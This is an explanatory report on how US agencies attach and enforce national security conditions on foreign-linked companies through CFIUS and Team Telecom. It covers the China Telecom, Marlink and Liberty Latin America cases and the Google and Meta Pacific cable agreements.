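# Security agreements and third-party monitors under CFIUS and Team Telecom

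## How the United States attaches security conditions to foreign-linked companies

The United States government screens certain foreign investments, and certain telecoms licences for companies with foreign owners, for dangers to national security. If officials think they can contain a danger, they may let the deal or licence go ahead on conditions that the company accepts in a binding document, called a mitigation agreement. The longer, negotiated form is a national security agreement, and shorter forms are called letters of agreement or letters of assurance. A company may have to keep a product line running for the military, store its data only in the United States, or keep its foreign owner's staff out of certain systems. Some agreements also require the company to hire an outside firm to monitor its compliance and report to the government.

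The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments. A smaller group of agencies led by the Justice Department, nicknamed Team Telecom, advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telecoms carriers. Some departments sit on both, but the two bodies have different legal powers, which matters most when a company breaks its commitments.

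### CFIUS and its power over transactions

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988 Congress gave the President power to stop foreign takeovers that threatened national security, and the President delegated the investigations to CFIUS. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office that the 1988 law did not itself let CFIUS set conditions, so the committee relied on the government's general right to make contracts when it signed its early agreements (*Foreign Investment in the U.S.*, 2024). Congress gave CFIUS the power to set conditions in 2007 and expanded its jurisdiction in 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act.

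CFIUS can act only on a "covered transaction." Covered transactions include mergers and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of an American business, some smaller investments that give a foreign person more than a passive role in certain kinds of business, and some purchases of land, including land near military sites. CFIUS has no power over an American company with no foreign investor or buyer, even if its technology is sensitive.

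Most filings are voluntary, but parties must file for some deals, including certain ones that involve critical technologies. The incentive to file is a safe harbour, which means that once CFIUS clears a deal, neither the committee nor the President will reopen it unless the parties misstated something material or materially breached a mitigation agreement. CFIUS may still discover deals that companies do not file. According to its annual report for 2025, it investigated 90 unfiled deals that year, made 62 official inquiries and requested nine filings.

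A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which can be followed by an investigation of up to 45 more, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. Parties may instead send a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. If a risk remains that no conditions would resolve, the committee can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to suspend or prohibit it. A prohibition can include an order to sell a business the foreign company has already bought, and no court may review the President's action. Companies therefore negotiate conditions knowing that the President could block or undo the deal.

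Title 50, section 4565(l) of the U.S. Code (2018) lets CFIUS, or a member agency acting for it, negotiate conditions with the companies in a deal or impose conditions on them, and enforce either kind, to reduce a national security risk that the deal creates. CFIUS can use this power to clear a deal on conditions, to impose temporary conditions on a deal that the parties completed before it finished its review, or to set terms for abandoning a deal in an orderly way, for example to protect data that the buyer has already seen.

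Congress has limited CFIUS's power to impose conditions. CFIUS must base any condition on a written analysis of the risk, and may not use its powers where other laws already give the government adequate means to address it. It must also conclude that the conditions resolve the concern, taking into account whether they are reasonably calculated to be effective and to allow verification, monitoring and enforcement. Officials make this judgement when the agreement is signed, and learn whether the terms work only later, if they are in a position to check.

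### Team Telecom and its power over licences

Team Telecom is the informal name of a federal committee that assesses foreign participation in American telecoms services. According to the Justice Department, executive branch agencies spent more than 20 years informally helping the FCC judge whether foreign ownership of a telecoms applicant raised security or law enforcement concerns. President Trump made this arrangement a formal committee in April 2020 through *Executive Order 13913*. The Attorney General chairs the committee, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other standing members. A larger group of officials, including the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, serves as advisers.

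A review usually begins when the FCC refers an application to the committee. Mayer Brown's *FCC Enforces Team Telecom Mitigation Commitments Against Marlink* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the typical cases: carriers' applications for international authorisations under section 214 of the Communications Act, applications to land submarine cables, transfers of such licences that involve reportable foreign ownership, and petitions to exceed the limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters. The committee has 120 days for a first review, starting when the chair considers the applicant's answers complete, and 90 more if it decides on a second assessment.

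Team Telecom can also review licences that the FCC granted long ago. A majority of its members can open a review to look for new risks, so telecoms licensees have no close equivalent to the safe harbour that CFIUS offers investors.

The committee ends its review with a recommendation to the FCC. For an application, it may state that it has no objection, advise refusal, or advise granting the licence only if the applicant complies with mitigation measures. For an existing licence, it may recommend new conditions or revocation. The members seek consensus and vote if they cannot reach it. The advisers have 21 days to object to a recommendation for refusal, revocation or any conditions outside an agreed standard set. If the members decided such a recommendation by vote, the chair must notify the President within seven days, and the FCC is notified no earlier than 15 days after the President.

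The FCC then makes the decision. If it accepts the advice, it writes the company's commitments into the licence as express conditions, so a company that breaks its commitments to the Justice Department also breaches its licence under the Communications Act. CFIUS can enforce its agreements itself, but Team Telecom depends on the FCC to make its terms licence conditions and to punish breaches of them. The order still allows individual agencies to make and enforce contracts with applicants under any other authority they have.

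### From a risk to a signed agreement

Suppose a foreign company wants to buy an American firm that holds the health records of people in the United States. The two companies file a notice with CFIUS. The Treasury picks at least one other agency with relevant expertise to help lead the case, and the Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to deliver a threat analysis. The committee's own analysis must cover threat, vulnerability and consequences, which here roughly mean whether the buyer or its government might want to exploit the records, whether owning the firm would let them do so, and how much harm would follow.

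GAO groups the risks that lead to conditions into a few types: the supply and integrity of products the government needs, data security, a site's closeness to something sensitive, and technology transfer. The type of risk largely determines how demanding the agreement is. GAO reviewed 19 agreements, too small a sample to represent the rest. The four about supply all had the same two basic terms, which required the company to keep making the product and to tell the government about certain developments, such as a decision to change production. The five about data or information security generally added more terms, including technical restrictions on access, and officials find them more laborious to monitor.

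Negotiations often take longer than the statute allows, so the parties withdraw the notice and file it again. CFIUS approved the withdrawal of 61 notices filed in 2025, 58 of them after the investigation had begun. In most of these cases, the companies had learned that CFIUS saw a risk and wanted time to consider its terms. The parties filed again in 51 of the 61 cases. Seven deals were abandoned because CFIUS could find no terms that would resolve the risk or because the parties would not accept the terms it proposed. Fifteen of the notices filed in 2025, about 7 per cent, were cleared with a mitigation agreement.

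The agreement for the firm with the health records might include terms like some of those CFIUS lists for 2025, which allow only authorised people to access sensitive data, keep the firm's networks separate from its owner's, and require the data to stay in the United States. The firm would also have to notify the government and receive its non-objection before changing where the data is stored. Some agreements restrict what the American business and the foreign investor may tell each other, or require approval before foreign nationals visit. An agreement binds the parties and their successors until it expires under its own terms or CFIUS ends it.

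The Treasury then names the monitoring agencies, the departments that will check compliance. Since 2019 it has named itself and at least one other for every new agreement. The lead agency is the company's main point of contact and usually the one that knows the subject. By law there must also be a compliance plan for each agreement, which settles:

- which agency has primary responsibility;
- how it will monitor compliance;
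- how often it will carry out reviews;
- whether an outside firm will take part;
- what happens if the company does not cooperate.

Agencies have interpreted this duty differently. Officials at the Department of Energy told GAO that they wrote a detailed plan for each agreement. The Department of Homeland Security wrote no separate plans because it considered the agreement and its internal guidance sufficient. CFIUS now reports that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has a plan.

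### Who checks compliance, and with what

The company's own appointees do the first checks on compliance. Seventeen of the 19 agreements in GAO's sample required the company to appoint people who met set criteria. The most common such post is the security officer, who handles routine compliance by making sure that the required policies exist, that staff follow them, and that suspected breaches are reported to the monitoring agencies. The security director, a board member, makes sure that the company's strategic decisions are consistent with the agreement. The company nominates candidates for both posts, and the monitoring agencies interview them and approve or reject them. Under one agreement, the company had 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a resident US citizen with no other nationality and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance.

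These people work for the company but have obligations to the government. CFIUS says on its website that they should be in frequent contact with the monitoring agencies and willing to meet them without anyone else from the company present. They should act as they reasonably believe the national security interest of the United States requires, and should not advise the company on anything that could conflict with that duty. If CFIUS wants the foreign investor to have no say in governing the business, it can require a proxy holder or voting trustee to take the investor's place.

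The defence sector used these devices first. A foreign-owned contractor that wants classified work must satisfy the Department of Defense that its owner cannot gain access to the secrets or direct the work. For decades, a standard remedy has been to give seats on the contractor's board to American citizens who hold security clearances, have no earlier ties to the owner and are approved by the department. In the stricter versions, proxy holders or trustees exercise the owner's votes. The programme still runs, and StoneTurn's *Mitigating National Security Threats in Commercial Transactions*, a consultancy's guide, gives its name as Foreign Owned, Controlled or Influenced (FOCI) and notes that a contractor may well have one agreement under it and another with CFIUS. The role of security director recognisably derives from that of the cleared outside director.

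Eleven of the 19 agreements required the company to write specific policies or procedures, on matters such as cybersecurity or physical access, and submit them to the monitoring agencies, which can demand changes. These policies turn a broad promise, such as "the parent will have no access", into rules that an inspector can check against records. One American company had to write a policy on what kinds of information it could share with its foreign acquirer. Another agreement called for a security plan for the systems that held protected data.

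Monitoring agencies check compliance with the security conditions through site visits. Most agreements, including 16 of the 19 in the sample, give the agencies the right to enter facilities, examine records and systems, and interview staff. The agencies arrange each visit and its agenda with the company. They meet managers, the security officer and the security director, talk to some ordinary employees, and follow up on earlier problems. They often bring specialists from their own departments, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. Afterwards they send the company their findings. In one case, they told the company to revise a policy and its staff training.

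Visits take time, and the agencies make few of them. Treasury officials told GAO that they thought a yearly visit was generally right, but that for many agreements they managed about one every three years. Department of Defense officials wanted no more than 15 agreements per case officer and had about 27. In 2025 the agencies made 40 visits, down from 79 the year before according to MLex (2026), with 234 agreements and conditions in force at the end of the year. Some agreements need no visit, since an official can confirm by other means that a factory still makes a certain part. An agreement about who can open a database is harder to check that way, which helps explain why the government wants a third party to monitor it.

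Eight of the 19 agreements required an outside firm to check the company's compliance. A third-party auditor determines whether the company complied during a set past period. A third-party monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the monitoring agencies throughout. One agreement provided for an initial audit and let the agencies demand another every year. Another required the company to replace certain software and hire a monitor, which reviewed the replacement on site and reported on it periodically.

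Companies hire auditors and monitors in broadly the same way. The company proposes a firm, and the monitoring agencies review its qualifications and approve or reject it. They can also comment on its work plan. The company signs the contract and pays the full cost, but the firm's reports go to the monitoring agencies. Congress saw that this arrangement was awkward and in 2018 told CFIUS to ensure that a monitor "owes no fiduciary duty to the parties". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put a client's interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must.

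Officials differ on how much to rely on third-party monitors. CFIUS describes their work as critical for finding gaps and suggesting improvements. But Treasury officials told GAO that they were hiring more staff partly to rely less on these monitors, and Department of Defense officials replied, in effect, that the whole committee should decide this.

### Breach, and the end of an agreement

Many agreements require companies to report their own suspected violations. The government also learns of breaches through monitors, auditors and site visits, and a lawyers' briefing on the site JD Supra adds tips from the public and information from other agencies to the list. Treasury officials told GAO that most violations were minor, such as a late report, and tended to occur in the first months, while a company was still building its procedures. The release of protected data would be a serious violation.

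The monitoring agencies usually address the danger before they assign blame. They can write to the company to set out the facts and agree with it on a remediation plan, which might include extra training or tighter internal controls. After one serious violation, Department of Defense officials had the company bring in a third-party auditor to determine the extent of the damage and asked it to preserve its records while the agencies considered enforcement.

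The monitoring agencies can do this much on their own, but a fine needs the consent of every member of CFIUS. The committee then notifies the company, which can petition for reconsideration before the penalty becomes final. When GAO reported, the maximum fine was $250,000 per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater; Mayer Brown notes that a later rule raised the maximum to $5 million per violation. According to U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* page, CFIUS can also withdraw the safe harbour and review the deal afresh, make the company file its future covered transactions for up to five years, or ask a court for an injunction. The new review is potentially the most serious of these, because it can lead to new conditions or a referral to the President.

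GAO found that in 2024 CFIUS had no written, committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement, no timetable and no agreed way to settle disagreements. Officials told GAO that this had delayed action on some violations. The Treasury accepted the criticism and said it would seek standard procedures that year.

Team Telecom enforces its conditions less directly. Its member agencies report material breaches to the committee, and if the company does not fix them, the committee can recommend that the FCC change or revoke the licence. The FCC can also investigate the breach and obtain a payment and a compliance programme from the company.

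Most CFIUS agreements have no end date. The Treasury and the lead agency must review each one periodically and amend or end it when the threat no longer justifies it. For example, the foreign owner may have sold its stake, the company may have stopped making the technology in question, or the Pentagon may no longer buy the product. GAO found no common criteria for these decisions and no fixed interval between reviews, and officials said some termination requests took many months. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and conditions in 2025.

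The current administration wants fewer open-ended obligations. The America First Investment Policy of February 2025, as quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman, favours agreements made up of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". This approach suits risks that a company can remove permanently, such as a suspect piece of software, much better than it suits the firm with the health records, whose foreign owner will have an interest in the data and opportunities to reach it for as long as it owns the firm.

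## China Telecom and Marlink: Team Telecom promises that were broken

Two telecoms companies made open-ended promises of this kind to the Justice Department and other agencies, and both broke them. China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, promised in 2007 to prevent unauthorised access to American customers' records. In 2021 the FCC revoked its licences and ordered it to stop providing the services they covered. Marlink, a satellite communications company in Houston with a Luxembourg parent, agreed in 2022 to notify the Justice Department 30 days before giving any foreign employee access to certain records and systems. It did not give that notice in time for 186 employees, and it paid $175,000 but kept its licences.

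Ownership explains this difference better than the breaches do. The FCC decided that no conditions could make a carrier under Chinese government control safe, and it treated the carrier's breach of its letter as a separate reason to act. It had no such objection to Marlink's owner, so it asked Marlink to fix a faulty procedure.

### What China Telecom promised in 2007

Section 214 of the Communications Act requires a carrier to get the FCC's authorisation before it builds, acquires or operates lines for interstate or international service. According to the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), the commission gave all carriers blanket permission for domestic service in 1999 but kept the power to withdraw it from any individual carrier. International service needs a separate application. China Telecom had two international authorisations, with file numbers from 2001 and 2002.

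The security conditions came several years later. In July 2007 the company, then called China Telecom (USA) Corporation, sought approval for a "pro forma" transfer of control, a change in corporate structure that leaves the ultimate owner in place. The application gave the agencies an opening to set conditions for a carrier already in the market. On 17 July the company's president signed a letter of assurances to the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. On 9 August the agencies petitioned the FCC to attach the letter to its approval, and the FCC did so. Both of the company's international authorisations then depended on it keeping its promises.

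The letter had five provisions, and the FCC later found that China Telecom had wilfully violated two of them. Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations*, a law firm's briefing, quotes both. The company had promised "to take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized access to U.S. records". It had also promised to notify the agencies of material changes to its services, and of any action that required a notice or application to the FCC. Under the letter's terms, a breach of any provision was sufficient grounds for revoking or terminating the authorisations.

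An official can check the duty to notify by comparing the FCC's files with the letters that the company has sent. The promise to take "all practicable measures" is much harder to check, because it specifies no system, sets no deadline and identifies nobody whose access would count as a breach. An official who wanted to hold the company to it would first have to learn how the company stored its records and who could open them, and then argue about what else it could practicably have done.

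The letter does not appear to have required an outside monitor. The company itself was responsible for the commitments that the agencies later relied on, so the agencies had to check compliance themselves or trust the company to report. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded, in *Threats to U.S. Networks*, that the agencies had done little to oversee Chinese state-owned carriers. China Telecom's case is at least consistent with this criticism, since almost 13 years passed between the letter and the agencies' recommendation that the FCC act on breaches of it.

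### Why the FCC withdrew China Telecom's licences

The agencies made that recommendation on 9 April 2020, five days after the executive order that turned Team Telecom into a formal committee. They filed a public version, a confidential business version and a classified appendix. The FCC had already voted unanimously in May 2019 to refuse an international licence to China Mobile USA, the American subsidiary of another state-owned Chinese carrier, as Crowell & Moring noted.

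China Telecom had several chances to respond. The FCC first ordered it to show cause why it should keep its authorisations, and the company replied in June 2020. In December 2020 the commission opened formal revocation proceedings, and the company replied again in March 2021. The commissioners adopted the final order on 26 October 2021 and released it on 2 November. The order gave the company 60 days to stop the services it provided under section 214.

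In its order, the FCC used two legal powers, revocation and termination. Revocation rests on the public interest and applied to both the domestic and the international authority. Termination rests on the breach of an express licence condition and applied only to the international authorisations, because only they were conditioned on the letter. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on mitigation agreements because it separates the FCC's judgement about the company from its judgement about the company's broken promises.

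On the public interest, the FCC reasoned roughly as follows:

- The Chinese government indirectly owned and controlled China Telecom, and the company was highly likely to have to comply with that government's requests without independent judicial oversight.
- The national security environment had changed since the FCC first authorised the company. Ownership by the Chinese government now created opportunities to gain access to American communications, or to store, disrupt or misroute them.
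- Apart from its ownership, the company had shown a lack of candour, trustworthiness and reliability in its dealings with the FCC and other agencies.
- Further mitigation would not resolve these concerns.

Most of this reasoning concerns what the owner could do. The FCC could find that the Chinese government had the means and legal power to try to use the company for espionage without establishing that it had done so. A company cannot disprove a risk arising from its ownership by behaving well, and perfect compliance with the 2007 letter would probably not have saved the licences. But the finding about candour did depend on the company's conduct, and the FCC described it as independent of the concerns about ownership.

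The FCC also stated that the unclassified record was enough by itself to justify revocation, and it treated the classified evidence as further support. Outsiders can therefore judge the commission's stated case from the public order. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed the order in 2022.

In 2021 the FCC also opened similar proceedings against China Unicom Americas, and against Pacific Networks and its affiliate ComNet. It revoked the section 214 authority of all three in 2022. The commission had granted these permissions years earlier, when it saw less danger in the same owners. China Telecom's 2007 agreement could not guarantee that the company would keep its own authority, whether or not it complied.

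### Marlink's 186 employees

Marlink provides satellite communications to ships and to customers on land. In 2001, when Marlink was called Telenor Satellite Mobile Services, the FCC authorised it to offer international service. The FCC separately licensed its earth stations, the antennas on land and on vessels that exchange signals with satellites. In 2021 Apax Partners, the investment firm that then controlled Marlink, agreed to sell its controlling interest to P8 Holding, and the two asked the FCC to approve the transfer of the licences.

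Team Telecom reviewed the sale. On 5 May 2022 Marlink and P8 Holding signed a letter of agreement with the Justice Department, and Team Telecom told the FCC that it had no objection if the FCC made compliance with the letter a condition. The FCC agreed and warned that any failure to comply would be grounds for declaring the international authorisation terminated without further action by the commission, and might also lead to fines.

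Marlink's clause was far more precise than anything quoted from China Telecom's letter. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Marlink, Inc* (2026), Marlink had to notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before it intended to give any foreign employee access to US records, domestic communications or domestic communications infrastructure. An official can check a promise like this by comparing a list of people who have access with the names the department has received.

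On 22 May 2024, two years after the FCC's approval, Marlink notified the Justice Department, citing its obligations under the letter, that it intended to give several foreign employees access to US records. Officials looked into the request and found signs that Marlink had already given foreign employees access without telling the department. They referred the matter to the FCC, whose Enforcement Bureau investigated and found that Marlink had an inadequate screening procedure and had failed to submit 186 foreign employees for timely vetting. These employees had access to its domestic infrastructure, certain types of customer information, or both.

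The breach came to light because Marlink eventually followed the procedure and an official examined what it sent. If officials had simply filed the notice, they would have learned only about the employees named in it. It is unclear from the FCC's public account whether officials would have discovered the problem another way, such as on a site visit.

The Justice Department later cleared all 186 employees, according to *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Pillsbury. This suggests that Marlink had not let in anyone whom the department would have tried to keep out. But the clause was supposed to give officials time to examine people before they reached the systems, and Marlink submitted the names only after the investigation had begun, when the employees already had access.

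Marlink settled on 8 January 2026 through a consent decree, a negotiated agreement that the FCC adopts as an order. It admitted the facts and agreed to make a "voluntary contribution" of $175,000 to the Treasury, or about $940 per employee. It also agreed to revise its procedures and controls on access by foreign employees, and to carry out a compliance plan with written operating procedures. The decree defines covered staff as all employees and agents who perform, supervise or manage duties related to the letter.

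The payment was mild compared with ending the authorisation, which the FCC had reserved the right to do. When the commission sets a fine, the law requires it to weigh the gravity of the violation and the company's culpability, record and ability to pay. Marlink had a reasonable claim to leniency on those criteria because its own notice led to the discovery and its employees all passed vetting.

### Was this the first enforcement?

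The FCC (2026) announced the Marlink settlement as the "First Ever Enforcement of Team Telecom Mitigation Agreement Violations". Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that the FCC and its partners were "adding real teeth" to such agreements. The "first ever" claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the FCC had terminated China Telecom's international authorisations in 2021 for violating a letter to the same departments and had settled a case over another letter in 2024.

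The 2024 case concerned Liberty Latin America, a Bermuda company that bought a mobile phone business in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Liberty applied to the FCC in November 2019, signed a letter of agreement to the Justice and Defense Departments on 1 July 2020, and completed the purchase that October, gaining more than a million customers. The letter names the seller as AT&T, which the FCC's decree calls only "Carrier 1". According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Liberty Latin America Limited* (2024), Liberty had promised to report in writing to the Justice Department within 72 hours of learning of information that reasonably indicated unauthorised access to customer information.

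In January 2023 intruders breached the systems of an AT&T vendor. Before the sale, AT&T had given the vendor data on its customers, some of whom had since become Liberty's customers. Liberty had never dealt with the vendor and did not know it held the data. AT&T told Liberty of the breach on 14 January. Liberty knew by 19 January at the latest that the breach affected its customers' information, so the deadline was 22 January.

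Liberty missed the deadline by more than two months. It believed AT&T should report the breach because the intruders had not touched any system belonging to Liberty or its own vendors. AT&T filed a report on 6 February but told Liberty it did not intend that report to cover Liberty's customers. At the end of February, AT&T sent a spreadsheet showing that the breach involved 130,690 accounts that had moved to Liberty. On 23 March, Liberty concluded that AT&T would not amend its report. Liberty filed its own report on 30 March and notified the Justice Department the next day.

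The FCC opened its investigation after receiving Liberty's late report. Liberty agreed to pay a civil penalty of $100,000 and to carry out a compliance plan. It had 30 days to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer, 120 days to revise its incident response plan, and six months to train its staff. It also had to test the response plan, report material non-compliance to the FCC within seven business days, and file annual reports.

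Liberty's case looks like enforcement of a Team Telecom letter on any ordinary reading. The FCC (2024) said the settlement concerned breach notification requirements "under national security agreement". The Enforcement Bureau's order explained the role of Team Telecom and its letters, and listed failure to comply with Liberty's letter among the matters investigated. Lawyers also described it this way. The JD Supra briefing *Data Security Is National Security* calls Liberty's 2020 letter an agreement "with Team Telecom", and Mayer Brown's note on Marlink said the FCC had "likewise" taken enforcement action over Liberty's letter in 2024.

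Marlink may have been first in narrower senses. If "Team Telecom" means only the formal committee that has existed since April 2020, Marlink could be the first company that the FCC penalised for breaking an agreement negotiated with the committee. According to a footnote in the Liberty order, Liberty applied before the executive order created the committee, so the FCC referred its application to the individual security agencies instead. China Telecom's letter is older still. Another possible distinction is that Marlink's violation consisted entirely of breaking its letter, whereas Liberty's settlement also covered the FCC's general rules on customer data. The press release did not draw either distinction, and the Justice Department had been negotiating and relying on such letters long before 2020.

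Enforcement has been rare and recent. China Telecom lost its licences in 2021. Pacific Networks and ComNet lost theirs in 2022, partly for breaking a 2009 letter of assurances. Liberty and Marlink kept their licences and paid $275,000 between them. Anyone signing such a letter before 2021 could reasonably have expected a breach to lead to little more than a conversation with the agencies.

### Finding breaches without an outside monitor

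The FCC credited a Justice Department referral for the Marlink case and mentioned no monitor. In Liberty's case, it acted on the company's own report. The government's public case against China Telecom came from the agencies to which the company had made its promises. We cannot estimate from these cases how many breaches went unnoticed, and they probably over-represent breaches that companies report or that leave traces in official files.

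Of these breaches, Marlink's would have been the easiest for a monitor to catch. The company had, or could have made, a list of accounts that could open the protected systems. It also had personnel records showing which employees were foreign and a record of the names it had sent to the Justice Department. A monitor with regular access to all three could have compared them every month. The comparison requires little technical skill and would not have depended on Marlink's screening procedure, which is what failed. A government official could have done the same on a site visit, though less often.

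Marlink may also have needed a competent security officer more than a monitor. The FCC attributed the lapse to an inadequate procedure and accepted a better internal procedure as the remedy. Paying an outside firm to watch continuously might be excessive for a single clause about employee access. The argument for a monitor is stronger when the company has a motive to hide the breach, because an internal officer's reports may then go no further than the chief executive.

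Liberty's case raises a different problem, because Liberty knew about the breach within days but disagreed about whose job it was to report it. A monitor inside Liberty with its own duty to report would have had no reason to join that dispute. It could have told the Justice Department in January that customer data had leaked and that two companies disagreed about who was responsible. The monitor would have been less useful in preventing the leak, since the data was held by a vendor that Liberty had never heard of. Someone would have had to ask AT&T during the sale which outside firms still had copies of the customers' records.

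Liberty and Marlink both paid after their own disclosures to the government led to investigations. Heavy penalties in such cases may discourage other companies from reporting their own breaches, which the system relies on them to do, but light ones give companies less reason to build the controls in the first place. Modest payments combined with required fixes are a defensible compromise, provided that a company that hides a breach can expect much worse. That threat is weak unless someone other than the company is likely to find the breach.

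China Telecom is the case in which a monitor is least likely to have solved the problem. A monitor could have tested whether the company was taking "all practicable measures" and reported missed notifications years before 2020, which would have given the agencies a better record and an earlier decision to make. But the FCC found that further mitigation would not address its concerns, and that finding was broad enough to cover a monitor. A monitor can record who opened a database, but it cannot stop the Chinese government from giving orders to its own company, which the FCC thought was highly likely to obey them.

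## Google's and Meta's Pacific cable: security agreements with American companies

Google and Meta are American companies, yet in December 2021 both signed national security agreements with the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. They wanted to operate the Pacific Light Cable Network, an undersea fibre-optic cable. American law requires a licence to land or operate a cable between the United States and another country, and the government may withhold or revoke that licence to promote national security. Team Telecom told the FCC that it would not object to a licence for the two companies if the licence required them to comply with the agreements.

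The agencies had worried about the project because one of its three original partners was a Hong Kong company that they linked to mainland China, and because the partners planned to land the cable in Hong Kong. Google and Meta removed the company and the landing from their application, but the company kept its share of the cable, so the agreements had to keep that company away from the equipment.

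### How the cable lost its Hong Kong landing

In 2017 subsidiaries of Google and Facebook (now Meta) applied with Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC) for a licence for a cable connecting the United States with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), the agencies called PLDC a subsidiary of Dr. Peng Telecom & Media Group, a mainland Chinese company, and thought a link to Hong Kong would give China a way to acquire Americans' personal data.

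The FCC let the partners build and test the American end of the cable under temporary permissions while the review continued. In April 2020 the Department of Justice announced that the agencies would not oppose six months of Google traffic to Taiwan if Google complied with a provisional security agreement. On 17 June Team Telecom recommended that the FCC deny the parts of the application that involved PLDC and Hong Kong, and grant the rest if Google and Facebook reached final agreements with the agencies. On 27 August the three partners withdrew their application, and Google and Facebook filed a new one without PLDC or Hong Kong.

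The final agreements took another 16 months, and the FCC (2022) granted the licence on 26 January 2022. By then the main trunk, about 11,800 kilometres long, and the section to Hong Kong were in place, though the companies had disconnected the Hong Kong section. A company that has already laid a cable has a strong reason to accept conditions on using it, so the temporary permissions probably strengthened the agencies' bargaining position.

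The trunk has six fibre pairs, each able to carry traffic in both directions. PLDC still owns four, which stay idle. Google owns one and uses it to reach Taiwan, and Meta owns one and uses it to reach the Philippines. PLDC has two-thirds of the votes on shared equipment, such as the power supply, because votes follow ownership of the pairs. Google and Meta told the FCC that PLDC could not use its investment to interfere with their rights, and that Google controlled access to PLDC's four pairs inside the United States.

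### What the companies promised

The Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Google covers the cable's link to Taiwan. Its *National Security Agreement* with Meta covers the link to the Philippines, and most of the terms are the same.

Many clauses concern PLDC, which may not operate the equipment on Google's link or have physical or remote access to it. Google may not put its equipment in any space that PLDC owns or can enter, or help PLDC gain a larger share of the cable. Google must tell the agencies within 48 hours if it has reason to believe that PLDC has tried to influence Google's business in a way meant to harm the cable's performance. It also needs the agencies' approval before giving PLDC financial information about the cable.

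Google also accepted limits on where the cable could go. It may not use any fibre pair that ends in Hong Kong, connect its link directly to a cable between Taiwan and Hong Kong, or set up anything equivalent to a direct fibre pair between the United States and Hong Kong. These clauses do not appear to stop Google from sending traffic on to Hong Kong by a less direct route. Google promised to pursue more connection points elsewhere in Asia, including in Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam, and to offer the agencies a briefing on its progress at least twice a year. The agreement commits Google only to pursuing these connections, and sets no number or deadline for them.

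The most drastic clause requires Google to be able to cut traffic to and from the United States, in whole or in part, within 24 hours of notice. Google must be able to do this by disconnecting circuits in the United States, and must configure its systems so that it can interrupt the optical signal. Google operates the equipment, so officials depend on the company to carry out the cutoff. The clause does not list when the agencies may give notice. Officials can at least test the capability in advance by asking engineers to show how they would use it.

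Each year Google must assess the risk to sensitive data that crosses the cable, including after the data leaves it, and send the assessment to the agencies. The assessment covers data about American people, companies and other organisations. Its weakness is that Google writes it and only has to make "reasonable efforts" to identify the relevant risks. The Department of Justice's announcement of the agreements, *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*, listed the assessments first among the main terms. It justified the agreements by citing China's efforts to collect Americans' personal data, China's access to other countries' data through its laws and infrastructure investments, and the growing amount of data that cables carry.

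Other clauses are tighter versions of promises that China Telecom, Marlink and Liberty made:

- **Security measures.** Google promised "practicable measures", much as China Telecom had, but its agreement sets a floor, which is generally recognised industry standards, and names published frameworks from the US standards institute and the international standards body as examples.
- **Access by individuals.** Marlink only had to give notice, and only for foreign employees. Google must wait for the agencies to approve each person, of any nationality, before letting them near the American equipment without an escort, except in emergencies.
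- **Breach reports.** Google has 48 hours, against Liberty's 72, to report incidents and attempted incidents, and must require its outside service providers to tell it about breaches within 48 hours of discovering them.

The agencies also control much of the routine engineering. Google must submit a list of its main equipment with the maker and model of each item, and get approval before changing suppliers or doing maintenance that alters the equipment. It needs the US Navy's permission to install distributed acoustic sensing, which uses a fibre-optic cable to detect vibrations, on the undersea part. If an official misses a deadline, Google's request is automatically approved only when the agencies had asked for more information and the extended period has run out. A government shutdown pauses the deadlines. Google therefore bears much of the burden when the agencies are slow.

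### Inspections and the optional audit

The agencies can visit any part of the cable's facilities on 48 hours' notice, or with no notice in urgent circumstances, and Google must give them unimpeded access. Meta's agreement allows 10 days' notice for sites abroad. Each company must also appoint a security officer, an information security officer and a compliance officer, all with the agencies' approval. It must normally give five days' notice, with its reasons, before dismissing any of them. Each company has also promised in writing not to retaliate against staff who report violations to management or the government.

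Neither company has to hire a standing monitor. The agencies may instead ask for an outside audit, normally no more than once a calendar year. Google nominates and pays the firm, as is usual, but the agencies approve the audit's method and scope before it starts and see the contract and the fee. They can also make their approval conditional on Google disclosing any earlier relationship with the firm. The auditor must send its reports to Google and the agencies, and meet the agencies without Google if they ask. Google writes its own risk assessment, but the auditor must evaluate it, which provides a partial check.

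This arrangement is cheaper than continuous monitoring and suits the cable fairly well. An inspector can establish from a visit and access logs whether the Hong Kong section is still disconnected and who can enter a landing station. A yearly check is less useful against a person with legitimate access who copies data between audits. The larger weakness is that no audit takes place unless officials ask for one, and under the agreement, they are to consider avoiding unreasonable costs when they decide.

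If Google breaks its promises, the agencies can ask the FCC to change or revoke the licence, fine the company or disable the Taiwan link. They can also sue, and Google has agreed in advance that a breach would cause the United States irreparable injury, which is usually one of the harder things to prove when seeking an injunction. They may seek to bar the subsidiary that holds the licence from government contracts. The FCC also attached the same termination warning that it gave Marlink later that year.

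### What is known about compliance

Very little is publicly known about how well the companies have complied. Anyone can read the agreements on the FCC's website. Google sends the agencies risk assessments and annual reports that must list every known breach, but its agreement does not require anyone to publish them. It is also unclear whether the agencies have ever asked for an outside audit.

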